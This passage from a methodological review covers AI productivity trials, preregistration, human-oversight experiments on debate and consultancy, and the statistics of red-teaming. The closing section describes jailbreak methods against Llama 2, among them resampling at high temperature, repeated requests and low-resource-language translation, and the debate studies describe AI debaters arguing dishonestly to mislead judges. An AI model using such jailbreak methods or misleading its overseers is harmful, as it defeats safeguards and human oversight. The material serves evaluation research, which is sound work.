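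To keep AI out of the control arm, the practitioners suggest restricted laptops, blocked websites (Hong's team used firewalls), separate schedules for the two arms, and an amnesty for participants who admit to breaking the rules. Tighter control makes the setting less like ordinary work. Prizes for good performance create a similar conflict, because they imitate real motivation but also give control participants a reason to cheat.

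Another suggestion, removing participants who break the rules, can introduce bias. Control participants who secretly use AI may be the ones who find the task hardest. Removing them would leave a control group that was stronger than the treatment group from the start, and AI would look less useful. A safer plan is to register a main analysis that keeps everyone in their assigned arm, and to report separately the results that exclude rule-breakers.

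### Developers who would not work without AI

A trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had a well-defined control condition that later became hard to maintain. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to complete 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they knew well. After the developers listed their tasks, the team randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, so every developer worked both with and without it.

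The rules for tasks without AI banned all generative AI, including autocomplete that used a language model. They allowed search engines and older kinds of autocomplete, even though some search engines use AI in the background. The team checked compliance by watching screen recordings. It found AI use in three of 54 recordings of tasks where AI was banned, and at least one of these breaches seemed accidental. Developers did not use AI in about 16% of the recordings where it was allowed.

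The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when AI was allowed. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Becker and colleagues warned in that paper that people who rely heavily on AI might not want to take part. One of the 16 developers said afterwards that they were unlikely to join another such study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. The problem became serious in METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers declined to participate, and that 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were withholding some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One participant compared working without AI to walking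 across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, and another completed none of the tasks for which AI was banned.

| Developers | AI tools from | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would shorten seven by 10% and three by 80%. AI would save 31% of the total time, but if the developer withholds the last three tasks from the trial, the measured saving will be 10%. METR therefore considers the later estimates probably too low and very weak evidence of how much AI had improved. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part.

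The developers withheld tasks before random assignment, so the comparison was still fair for the tasks they submitted, but the result no longer described their ordinary work. Abandoning a task after learning that AI is banned is a more serious problem, because the completed tasks in the two conditions may then differ in difficulty. A registration can't prevent either problem, but it can commit the team to reporting how many people declined, how many tasks participants withheld, and how many they abandoned in each condition.

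METR considered paying more for shorter, more intensive experiments. It also considered assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but it would discourage even more of them from joining and make a real effect harder to detect.

In a later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), both arms had AI. Participants used either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6, and all had eight hours to make the same program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

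This design measures how much a newer model adds compared with an older one, which is useful when a company is deciding whether to release an upgrade. But it can hide a large total effect. If five successive models each make people 1.2 times as fast as the one before, each trial will show a modest gain, but the combined speed-up will be about 2.5 times. One of Paskov's practitioners called this a "boiling frog" problem. Researchers could guard against it by using one old model as a permanent reference, provided its developer keeps it available.

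Surveys do not use a control group. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced because of AI. Their answers can cover work that people would never attempt without AI, which a timed task misses. However, the answers depend on people knowing what they would have achieved without AI, and the developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

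### Expectations and skill

Since AI has no convincing placebo, part of any measured effect may come from what participants expect. People with a chatbot may try harder because they think they have an advantage, and people without one may give up sooner. Several developers in METR's 2025 trial said taking part led them to overuse AI, although the slowdown measured in the trial did not clearly depend on how they described their use.

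The practitioners recommend hiding the assignments from graders and analysts. This takes little effort, but it leaves the participants' own expectations in place. An estimate of what will happen after a chatbot's release should include the effects of such expectations, because people who use it at home have them too, but they are a problem when a team wants to isolate what the model itself contributes. The registration should therefore state whether the trial is meant to estimate the effect of release or the model's own contribution. Oversight experiments are often easier to blind, since a participant who sees one version of an AI's answers need not know that another version exists.

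Participants' skill with AI can also affect the results. One practitioner pointed out that a complete novice might get little from a chatbot today but succeed after six months of practice. Teams can recruit people with a certain level of experience, balance experience across the arms, train everyone, or adjust for skill in the analysis. Selective recruitment makes it harder to find enough people, and training may make participants more capable than the public the study is meant to represent.

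Adjusting for skill also requires a reliable measure of it, and self-reported experience was not always reliable in METR's trial. The only developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience with the AI code editor Cursor seemed to work about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might matter. After publication, a second developer told the team that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. Including that developer's tasks reduced the estimated benefit to roughly zero. A short practical test before the trial would be better evidence than reported hours, though it would take some of the participants' time.

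### One experiment with 2,430 specifications

Vaccaro's simulation of anchoring shows how much a result can depend on how researchers set up the AI. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the initial number and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting that number, five questions and two rules for handling outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. AI agents took the place of people in all of them.

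For each specification, she calculated an index of how far the initial number pulled the estimates towards it. Zero means no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The AI agents' scores ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the number, to above 1. A researcher could have defended any of these specifications.

Testing several models does not solve this if the researcher chooses which ones to report after seeing the results. There are 84 ways to choose three models from nine, so a paper could present three that happen to agree as evidence of a robust finding. The range of results in the simulation shows that "we tested a language model" is too vague a description, but it doesn't show how common each result was. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative, and some of the spread may reflect real differences between questions or between near and distant anchors.

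One registration template asks for the exact model identifier, the date of access, the settings and the full text of every prompt. It also asks researchers to say in advance how they will handle refusals and failed responses. If they plan to check several models or prompts, they list them all beforehand and report every result. They also confirm that data collection has not begun.

The template also requires a history of pilot runs, including how many versions of the prompt the team tried, which models it tested, and whether early results influenced the hypotheses. Researchers then can't tune prompts in private and register only the one that worked, unless they lie about their pilots. Vaccaro argues that a dated record makes lying riskier, but this is true mainly when someone can compare the record with the team's raw outputs.

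She also responds to the economist John Horton and colleagues, who argue that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She thinks the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because nothing else limits how many versions a team can try. Sharing the final code doesn't help much, since it lets others repeat the reported version but doesn't reveal the abandoned ones.

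Most of the template carries over to experiments with human participants, and the fields for the model, prompts and settings need almost no changes. The pilot history would also have to cover human participants, including how many took part and any tasks the team dropped on which AI made no difference. Because the template was designed for AI agents, a team would also need to add fields for user training, usage limits and the rules for the control group.

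Running every specification is impractical when each one needs its own participants. With 100 people for each of the 2,430 versions, Vaccaro's experiment would need 243,000 participants. A team could instead randomly assign participants in the treatment arm to one of three system prompts and commit to reporting all three results. Each prompt would have fewer users, so the trial could detect only large differences between prompts, but readers would get some idea of whether the main finding depended on the wording.

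Vaccaro's template also lets teams make decisions in stages if they set the rules beforehand. In her example, a pilot proves too hard, and the team then gives the AI agents a preset amount of extra context. A human trial could handle changes in the AI the same way. The registration might state that if the provider withdraws the model, the remaining participants in the treatment arm will use a named replacement and the team will report the two periods separately. Such a rule would have helped a team testing Fable 5 in June 2026.

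### Whether registration can keep up with new models

A model may be obsolete before a trial's results appear, but skipping registration would barely make the results more current. Most of the delay comes from recruiting people, running the trial and analysing the data, and filling in a registration form adds little. Registered Reports add more delay because peer review takes place before data collection. For a model that may be replaced within months, a dated registration and a public analysis plan are usually the better choice.

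Results on old models can also remain useful if the records are good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the Cambridge trial in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* One task required participants to choose the right DNA fragments and then join them. According to the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials had asked for the right fragments, yet only 12 completed the task, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

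The notebooks suggested otherwise. Many participants requested several fragments, and 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four chose the right fragments but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did (41%). Some of the others had followed bad advice from the models, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The trial is therefore a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, even though it found no clear benefit from the old ones.

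This reanalysis is also limited because the team recoded the outcome after the results were known, and because novices might not follow a newer model's better advice correctly. Only another trial could show whether they would. Researchers could attribute a different result to the newer model only if the tasks, the training and the control group's rules stayed the same.

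## Experiments on human oversight of AI

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. A company could try to demonstrate this by using a checklist to confirm, for instance, that its overseers are trained and that a stop button exists. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with testing whether overseers detect bad outputs and intervene or override decisions when they should. Only such testing can show that oversight works, and it requires an experiment in which the researchers know which outputs are wrong.

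### What the experiments measure

The simplest oversight task is to accept or reject an AI's output. Researchers can score the same set of decisions in several ways:

| Measure | Calculation | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of wrong outputs that people reject | Someone who rejects everything scores 100% |
| Wrongful rejection rate | Share of correct outputs that people reject | Someone who accepts everything scores a perfect 0% |
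| Overall accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | The result depends on how many outputs are wrong |
| Reliance | How often, or how far, people move towards the AI's answer | Following good advice and following bad advice both raise it |
| Confidence | How sure people are, compared with how often they are right | Confidence can rise while accuracy stays the same |
| Time | Minutes per decision | Speed can come from skill or from inattention |

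Suppose an aid, such as a panel showing the evidence behind each answer, raises the catch rate from 60% to 72% and the wrongful rejection rate from 10% to 18%. Overall accuracy equals e × c + (1 − e) × (1 − w), where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate and w the wrongful rejection rate.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Accuracy without the aid | Accuracy with the aid |
|---|---|---|
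| One in ten | 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 87% | 0.1 × 0.72 + 0.9 × 0.82 = 81% |
| Half | 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 75% | 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 77% |

The aid lowers accuracy when fewer than 40% of the outputs are wrong and raises accuracy when more than 40% are. A team that has not fixed the error rate in advance can therefore determine whether the aid appears to work by choosing how many errors to plant. If the team has not fixed the primary outcome either, it can report the catch rate and claim success at any error rate.

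Studying a realistically low error rate takes a lot of data. Someone who reviews 40 answers at an error rate of 10% sees only four errors, which is too few to measure that person's catch rate well. Researchers therefore have a legitimate reason to plant many errors.

Overall accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. Among 1,000 outputs with 100 errors, the aid catches 12 more errors and rejects 72 more correct outputs. The aid is worth using if missing an error is more than six times as bad as rejecting a correct output. If only ten of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, missing an error must be more than 66 times as bad.

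Psychologists use a statistic called d′ ("d-prime") to measure how well people tell good answers from bad ones, separately from how readily they reject answers in general. It converts the catch rate and the wrongful rejection rate into units of the normal distribution and subtracts the second from the first. In this example, d′ barely changes, from 1.53 to 1.50, so the aid has made people more likely to reject answers but no better at telling good ones from bad.

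### People and AI, separately and together

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. This is close to an oversight task, although few of the experiments were about safety.

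Results are given as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because picking the higher of two noisy scores after the experiment tends to select one inflated by luck. It may also be the wrong comparison for safety, because an overseer who lowers average accuracy but prevents a rare disaster may be well worth having. The 2024 team recommends measures that account for how much harm different errors cause.

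Averages also conceal large differences between tasks. The team describes an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who know a subject well may also be better at telling when to overrule the AI. In the meta-analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were the stronger partner (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). This is the paper's most striking pattern, but the comparison was not registered. The registered comparison was between kinds of task, and it found that the combination did worse than the better partner on decisions (g = −0.27) and perhaps better on creating content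 (g = 0.19, but with only 34 results).

Vaccaro and colleagues used Egger's test to look for publication bias. Small studies give noisier estimates, so if journals prefer positive results, the small studies that get published will tend to show larger effects than the big ones. The test found no such pattern in the comparison with the better partner (p = 0.438), but a clear one in the comparison with people alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers and journals mostly care whether AI helps people, and so would select studies on that result. They did not correct for the bias, because corrections can overshoot. The effect of 0.64 relative to people alone is therefore probably too high. The effect of −0.23 relative to the better partner is more trustworthy, since a preference for positive results would have pushed it upwards.

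Many papers left out the standard deviations the team needed to calculate effect sizes. The team worked them out from confidence intervals or raw data where it could, wrote to authors, and used software to measure some values from published charts. It excluded a study when the paper lacked the numbers and its authors did not reply. Dropping the estimated values barely changed the result (g = −0.21), but the team could not run a similar check on the excluded studies.

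The team also lists preregistration among the features it coded for each study, but its table of results by feature omits it. Comparing registered and unregistered experiments would help show whether registration changes findings in this field. The data are public, so others could make this comparison.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. They registered the search and the main analyses beforehand. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Egger's test again suggested possible publication bias only in the comparison with people alone, although a method that estimates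 how many studies are missing found none.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. For the rest, readers can't tell whether the person improved on the AI's performance. The analysis also excludes preprints, which leaves out a good deal of AI safety research.

Some minor findings changed between the two analyses. In the 2024 analysis, AI explanations made no detectable difference to how much the AI helped people. In the 2026 analysis, they were associated with larger gains (p = 0.002). Better explanations from newer models could account for this change, but it could also be due to chance, because the 2026 team tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. The team describes these analyses as exploratory.

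### Debates in front of human judges

Debate between two copies of a model is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Its proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer. In most of these experiments, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

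Early results were mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help judges answer questions about a long text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debaters could read a source text that the judges could not see, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. When the human debaters were more skilled, accuracy rose with debate and fell with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) reported a similar benefit of debate for human judges when the debaters were AIs. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reported that stronger AI consultants misled judges more.

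Hiding a text from the judge gives the debaters an artificial advantage, and later studies have mostly tried to avoid this. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*) recruited judges with differing prior beliefs about COVID-19. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

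Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Participants picked one of two statements, read three rounds of argument between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In three of the five experiments, people answered the same question before and after a debate:

| What participants saw | People | Right before | Right after |
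|---|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% before the discussion |
| A debate, then a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% before the discussion |

In the fifth experiment, 58.4% of the 89 participants chose the correct answer to a related question after the debate. Discussion barely changed accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% after people talked to one another and from 54.3% to 57.1% after they talked to the AI models.

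All three groups that read a debate improved, but only the 16-point gain in the second row was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The groups' combined accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. This combined gain is better evidence for debate than the single significant result because it does not depend on which group the researchers chose to emphasize.

The rules of the debate may have made lying harder. Each debater had to keep to a broad position, so the dishonest side sometimes had to argue that reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed. A dishonest AI that could choose its own lie would probably choose a subtler one. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average cases, not worst cases. They also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

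### An AI that is usually right

Always trusting a consultant that is wrong half the time gives 50% accuracy, which is easy to beat. Recchia and colleagues wanted a harder and more realistic comparison, so they used an AI that was right on 75% of questions and told participants it was right most of the time. They registered two studies on the Open Science Framework.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, questioned a GPT-3.5 model for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they consulted the AI, but the AI alone scored 75% (p = 0.007 for the difference between 71% and 75%), contrary to the team's prediction that people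 with the AI would beat the AI alone.

The effect of reading both arguments depends on the measure:

| Measure | Effect of reading both arguments |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (registered) | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (exploratory) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Match between stated probabilities and results (registered) | Worse (p = 0.006) |

Researchers could have published only the second row or only the third, depending on whether they were enthusiastic or sceptical. Because Recchia and colleagues had registered their hypotheses, they begin their summary by reporting no overall benefit and present the second row as a lead to follow up.

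The researchers also examined how participants caught the AI's errors. In 72 conversations, participants answered correctly even though the AI had given the wrong answer when the researchers asked it beforehand. In 20 of these, the AI argued for the right answer when it talked to the participant. Four people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. People drew out contradictions or other useful information by probing the AI in only 40 of the conversations. A study that lets people chat with a live model can therefore credit them with catching errors that the model never repeated to them.

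For the second study, the team hired 106 freelancers, who each researched 48 questions online, spending about 20 minutes on each. All of them saw GPT-4's answers, and half also got a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested for checking each answer. Basic pay was $17.50 a question, or about $89,000 in total, and writing a registration costs very little by comparison.

The suggestions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without (p = 0.19). In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Another ten people worked without any AI and also averaged 73%, but the team treats that figure as exploratory because the group was small.

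### People reviewing automated decisions

Outside debate research, experimenters have long studied people who review a computer's recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them. In another study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Judges in Kentucky changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

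An hour-long experiment would have captured the Kentucky judges' first reaction and missed the drift. People might also improve with practice if somebody told them which of their decisions were wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the 2024 meta-analysis, argues that experiments should build in and test this kind of learning. A registration should state when the team will measure performance and whether participants will get feedback, because either could change the result.

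Yan's experiment on permission rules for AI agents is an example of a registered study of human reviewers. The plan was on the Open Science Framework before the main data collection, and Yan reports following its outcomes, exclusions and statistical models. Yan measured both the unrequested actions that people blocked and whether the agent completed the actions the user needed. Without the second measure, a protection that blocked everything would appear to work.

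Yan does not claim that the groups were equivalent on this second measure, because the registration had not included a non-inferiority margin (the largest acceptable loss).

Carro and colleagues were less cautious on a similar point. They suggest that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions, because their judges did about equally well on the question debated and on a related one. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the data are compatible with either full transfer or none.

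### Choices that could change the conclusions

These studies left very different records against which to check their conclusions:

| Study | Registration | Main outcome | Changes and unplanned analyses | Public materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Yes | Eight hypotheses; the comparison with the AI alone set the sample size | Corrected errors in the plan; added simpler models where the planned ones failed | Registration, instructions |
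| Recchia and colleagues, second study | Yes | Three hypotheses, starting with the number of correct answers | Changed pay and instructions partway through | Registration, instructions |
| Yan | Yes | Several registered outcomes, corrected for multiple tests | Reports following the plan; labels exploratory analyses | Link to the registration |
| Carro and colleagues | The methods section mentions none | Accuracy after the debate or consultancy | No public plan to compare with | Data and code |
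| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | The combination against the better partner | Marks which features it had registered | Data and code |

Carro and colleagues claim that debate works and consultancy does not, but the support for this claim depends on which outcome the reader uses. They named accuracy after the debate as the main measure. On it, 53 of 92 debate judges and 39 of 80 consultancy judges ended with the right answer, and a simple test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.25. Comparing how much each group changed gives a p-value of about 0.03, before correction for other tests.

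Comparing changes in score is a reasonable way to allow for different starting points. But the debate group started at 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so its score would probably have risen somewhat even if people had answered at random the second time. A registration could have specified which comparison counted, but it couldn't have shown whether the low start was bad luck.

Registration could also have strengthened the result. In the debate group, 19 people switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, which gives an uncorrected p-value of about 0.003. The published figure of 0.028 is higher because the team corrected for its many other tests. If the team had registered this comparison as its primary one, it could have reported the lower figure, which meets even the 0.005 threshold that Kelly and colleagues propose.

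The exclusions are harder to assess. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They removed those who failed an attention check or finished "in a short time". When the groups with right and wrong initial beliefs were unequal in size, a program randomly removed some people from the larger group. Because participants took the attention check after reading the arguments, it could remove more of the weakest judges from a more tiring format and make that format look better. Recchia and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by registering exact limits, including an average of at least two minutes per question.

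The paper's strongest figure for debate, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%, comes from simulated votes. After the experiments, the team put existing participants into groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted if more confident members' votes had counted for more. This is a sensible way to explore an idea without running another experiment, but confirming it would require a new experiment with real panels and a registered voting rule.

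Recchia's second study shows how a partial report could have misled readers. The team recruited in two waves, as registered, and changed the pay and instructions between them. People with the suggested questions did significantly worse in the first wave (p = 0.027) but not in the second (p = 0.54). A registered secondary analysis of both waves, using a more complex model, also found that they improved less (p = 0.010). The conclusion that the suggestions made no significant difference depends on the team having named the simpler test as primary, and a reader may reasonably suspect that the suggestions did slight harm.

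A different error rate could have reversed the main finding of Recchia's first study. Participants caught about 38% of the AI's errors and went wrong on roughly 18% of the questions it had answered correctly. At the study's error rate of 25%, this made them less accurate than the AI. If the AI had been wrong half the time and participants had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been about 60%, ten points higher than the AI's. This is only an illustration, because participants would probably have trusted the AI less if they had known it was wrong that often. But it helps explain why debate looks better in studies where the consultant is wrong half the time.

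The choice of questions matters for similar reasons. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model outperformed both people and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and found that, on factual questions, people were right less often when they questioned the model for more than one turn. Much of the success could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This strategy works only while people know things the model does not, so it offers little reassurance about more capable systems.

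One of two findings that hold up better is that people who can overrule a more accurate AI usually end up less accurate than the AI alone. This was the average result in both meta-analyses and in Recchia's registered test, across different models, tasks and kinds of participant.

Confidence can also grow without accuracy. The confidence of Carro's consultancy judges rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while their accuracy slipped. Recchia's freelancers grew more confident in wrong answers after 20 minutes of research. A method that makes people easier to fool could therefore appear successful in an oversight experiment that used confidence or trust as its primary outcome. Confidence is still somewhat useful for sorting decisions, because the most confident judges in Carro's debates were right about 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall.

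### A registry entry, filled in

The imagined team from earlier sections wants to know whether people catch more AI errors when they can see the evidence behind each answer. Its first plan had 20 errors among 40 answers. A revised entry might read as follows, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Registered before recruitment; no data collected |
| Hypothesis | People who see the evidence reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more correct ones |
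| AI system | Exact model version, settings and prompts attached; all answers saved in advance |
| Task set | 600 real answers on law, medicine and history; two experts check each one independently |
| Error rate | 10%: each person judges 54 correct and 6 wrong answers, drawn at random from the 600 |
| What people know | The AI is right most of the time, but not always |
| Participants | 400 adults fluent in English, with no qualification in the three subjects |
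| Screening | Two comprehension questions, both before assignment to an arm |
| Arms | Answer with quoted evidence, or answer alone; a computer assigns 200 people to each at random |
| Primary outcome | Share of the 6 wrong answers that each person rejects, in one session without feedback |
| Non-inferiority margin | Wrongful rejections may rise by at most 4 percentage points |
| Reason for sample size | A 94% chance of detecting a 10-point rise in the catch rate, if individual scores have a standard deviation of 28 points |
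| Main analysis | Difference between the two arms' averages, with a 95% confidence interval; everyone stays in their assigned arm |
| Rule for success | The interval for the catch rate lies above zero, and the interval for wrongful rejections lies below +4 points |
| Exclusions | None in the main analysis; a second analysis drops people who average under 10 seconds per answer |
| Missing decisions | Count as acceptances, since an unchecked answer would reach the user |
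| Secondary outcomes | Overall accuracy, compared with the 90% from accepting everything; minutes per answer; stated confidence |
| Exploratory analyses | Results by subject and by initial confidence |
| Disputed answers | If the experts reverse a verdict, the team drops that answer from both arms before seeing results by arm, and lists it |
| Stopping rule | Stop at 400 people; no analysis before then |
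| Pilots | 40 people and three screen layouts, with all results attached |
| Funding | No money or free access from the model's developer |

Several entries respond to problems in the published studies. Saving the AI's answers in advance ensures that a wrong answer is wrong for everyone who sees it. Screening participants before assigning them to a version avoids removing people because of how they reacted to one version. The large pool of answers matters because some errors are far harder to spot than others. In Recchia's second study, differences between questions were about three times as large as differences between people, on the scale used. If everyone saw the same six errors, the result could depend on which six were chosen.

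The aid must pass both parts of the rule to count as a success. The second test can only make success harder, so the team doesn't need a stricter threshold to account for running two tests. The aid in the opening example would fail because it raises wrongful rejections by eight points, twice the limit, even though it raises the catch rate by 12 points.

The 4-point margin reflects a judgement about how many good answers are worth losing to stop one more error. If 100 of 1,000 answers contain errors, a 10-point rise in the catch rate stops ten more errors, and a 4-point rise in wrongful rejections discards 36 more good answers. This team therefore accepts losing nearly four good answers for each extra error it stops. A team whose reviewers check commands that could delete a hospital's records might accept losing a hundred good answers per error, and should register a wider margin before it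 sees any results.

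## Red-teaming reports and company model reports

Researchers running an oversight experiment know which answers are wrong and how many each person will see. Red-team testers don't have this information, and they change their approach as they learn what works. One harmful answer proves that a weakness exists but not how often it appears. If the testers find nothing, readers can't conclude much unless they know how hard the testers tried.

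### How much an unsuccessful search reveals

Suppose an attack works once in every 100 tries on average, and each try is independent. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who stops after ten tries has only about a 10% chance of finding out that the attack works.

The same arithmetic also gives the highest success rate that an unsuccessful search leaves open:

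| Tries | Chance of at least one success, if the attack works 1% of the time | Success rate still plausible if every try fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Up to 95% |
| 10 | 10% | Up to 26% |
| 100 | 63% | Up to 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Up to 0.3% |

"Plausible" here means that a run of failures that long would still happen at least 5% of the time. After 100 failures, an attack might still work on 3% of tries. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 more tries would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

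These limits apply only to the attack that the testers repeated, not to attacks that nobody thought of. A human tester's tries are also rarely independent, because the tester uses each refusal to decide what to change next.

How much repeated tries help an attacker also depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reports that the model averaged 0.45 per question on a biology test, and 0.81 when only the best of 30 answers to each question counted. Anthropic preferred the average as a measure of risk because an attacker could not have checked which of the 30 answers was right. Someone trying to get an insult or a phishing email out of a chatbot can see at once when it has worked, so the best of many tries is the better measure for such attacks.

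### Comparing attack success rates

Researchers often summarise red-teaming results as an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) argues that many comparisons of these rates are not like for like. The paper accepts red-teaming as a way to search for examples, but objects when people conclude from the rates that one model is safer, or one attack stronger, than another.

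The attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeded, not the share of attempts that worked. A researcher who allows more attempts per request will therefore get a higher rate from the same attack.

Their main example is a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around a model's safeguards, on Llama 2, an older model from Meta. The new method, which varied the settings that control randomness in the model's answers, scored 89%. An established method, which adds a computer-generated string of characters to the request, scored 31%. But the researchers collected 392 answers per request for the new method, eight at each of 49 settings, and used the most promising one. For the old method they judged a single answer. Even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

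Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. The new jailbreak may still be better, but readers can't tell from these numbers.

They then repeated part of the experiment. When they counted one answer per request, the success rate stayed at around 20% under nearly every setting. When they counted the best of 49 answers, it rose with temperature. To see why, suppose two models are each tested on 100 harmful requests. The first has a 1% chance of complying with each request on each try. The second always complies with one request and never with the other 99. With one try per request, both have an average success rate of 1%. With 100 tries per request, the first complies at least once with about 63 of the requests, and the second still complies with only one. Raising the temperature made Llama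 2 more like the first model.

Sending the same request repeatedly was a strong attack. The team took 160 requests from an earlier study and sent each one to Llama 2 50 times at a high temperature, without a jailbreak. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap may mean nothing. Still, anyone who proposes a jailbreak that takes 50 tries should show that it works better than sending the plain request 50 times.

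Some of the requests were also harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues directly tested the effect of the number of tries in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). They ran eight attacks on three models with downloadable weights, using the same 50 harmful requests. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points. The rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 answers per request, and the story attack only one. When both were allowed up to five, the story attack did better by 50 points. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the number of answers may not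 explain the whole reversal.

The team also gave Llama 2 the 50 requests with no attack. None succeeded with one answer per request, but half did with 100 answers per request, according to one of the team's three judges, a language model that scored answers against written criteria.

The choice of judge mattered even more than the number of tries. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the answer back:

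| Judge | What counts as a success | Success rate of the translation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | The answer contains no standard refusal phrase | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | The answer's risk score exceeds 0.5 | 62.7% |
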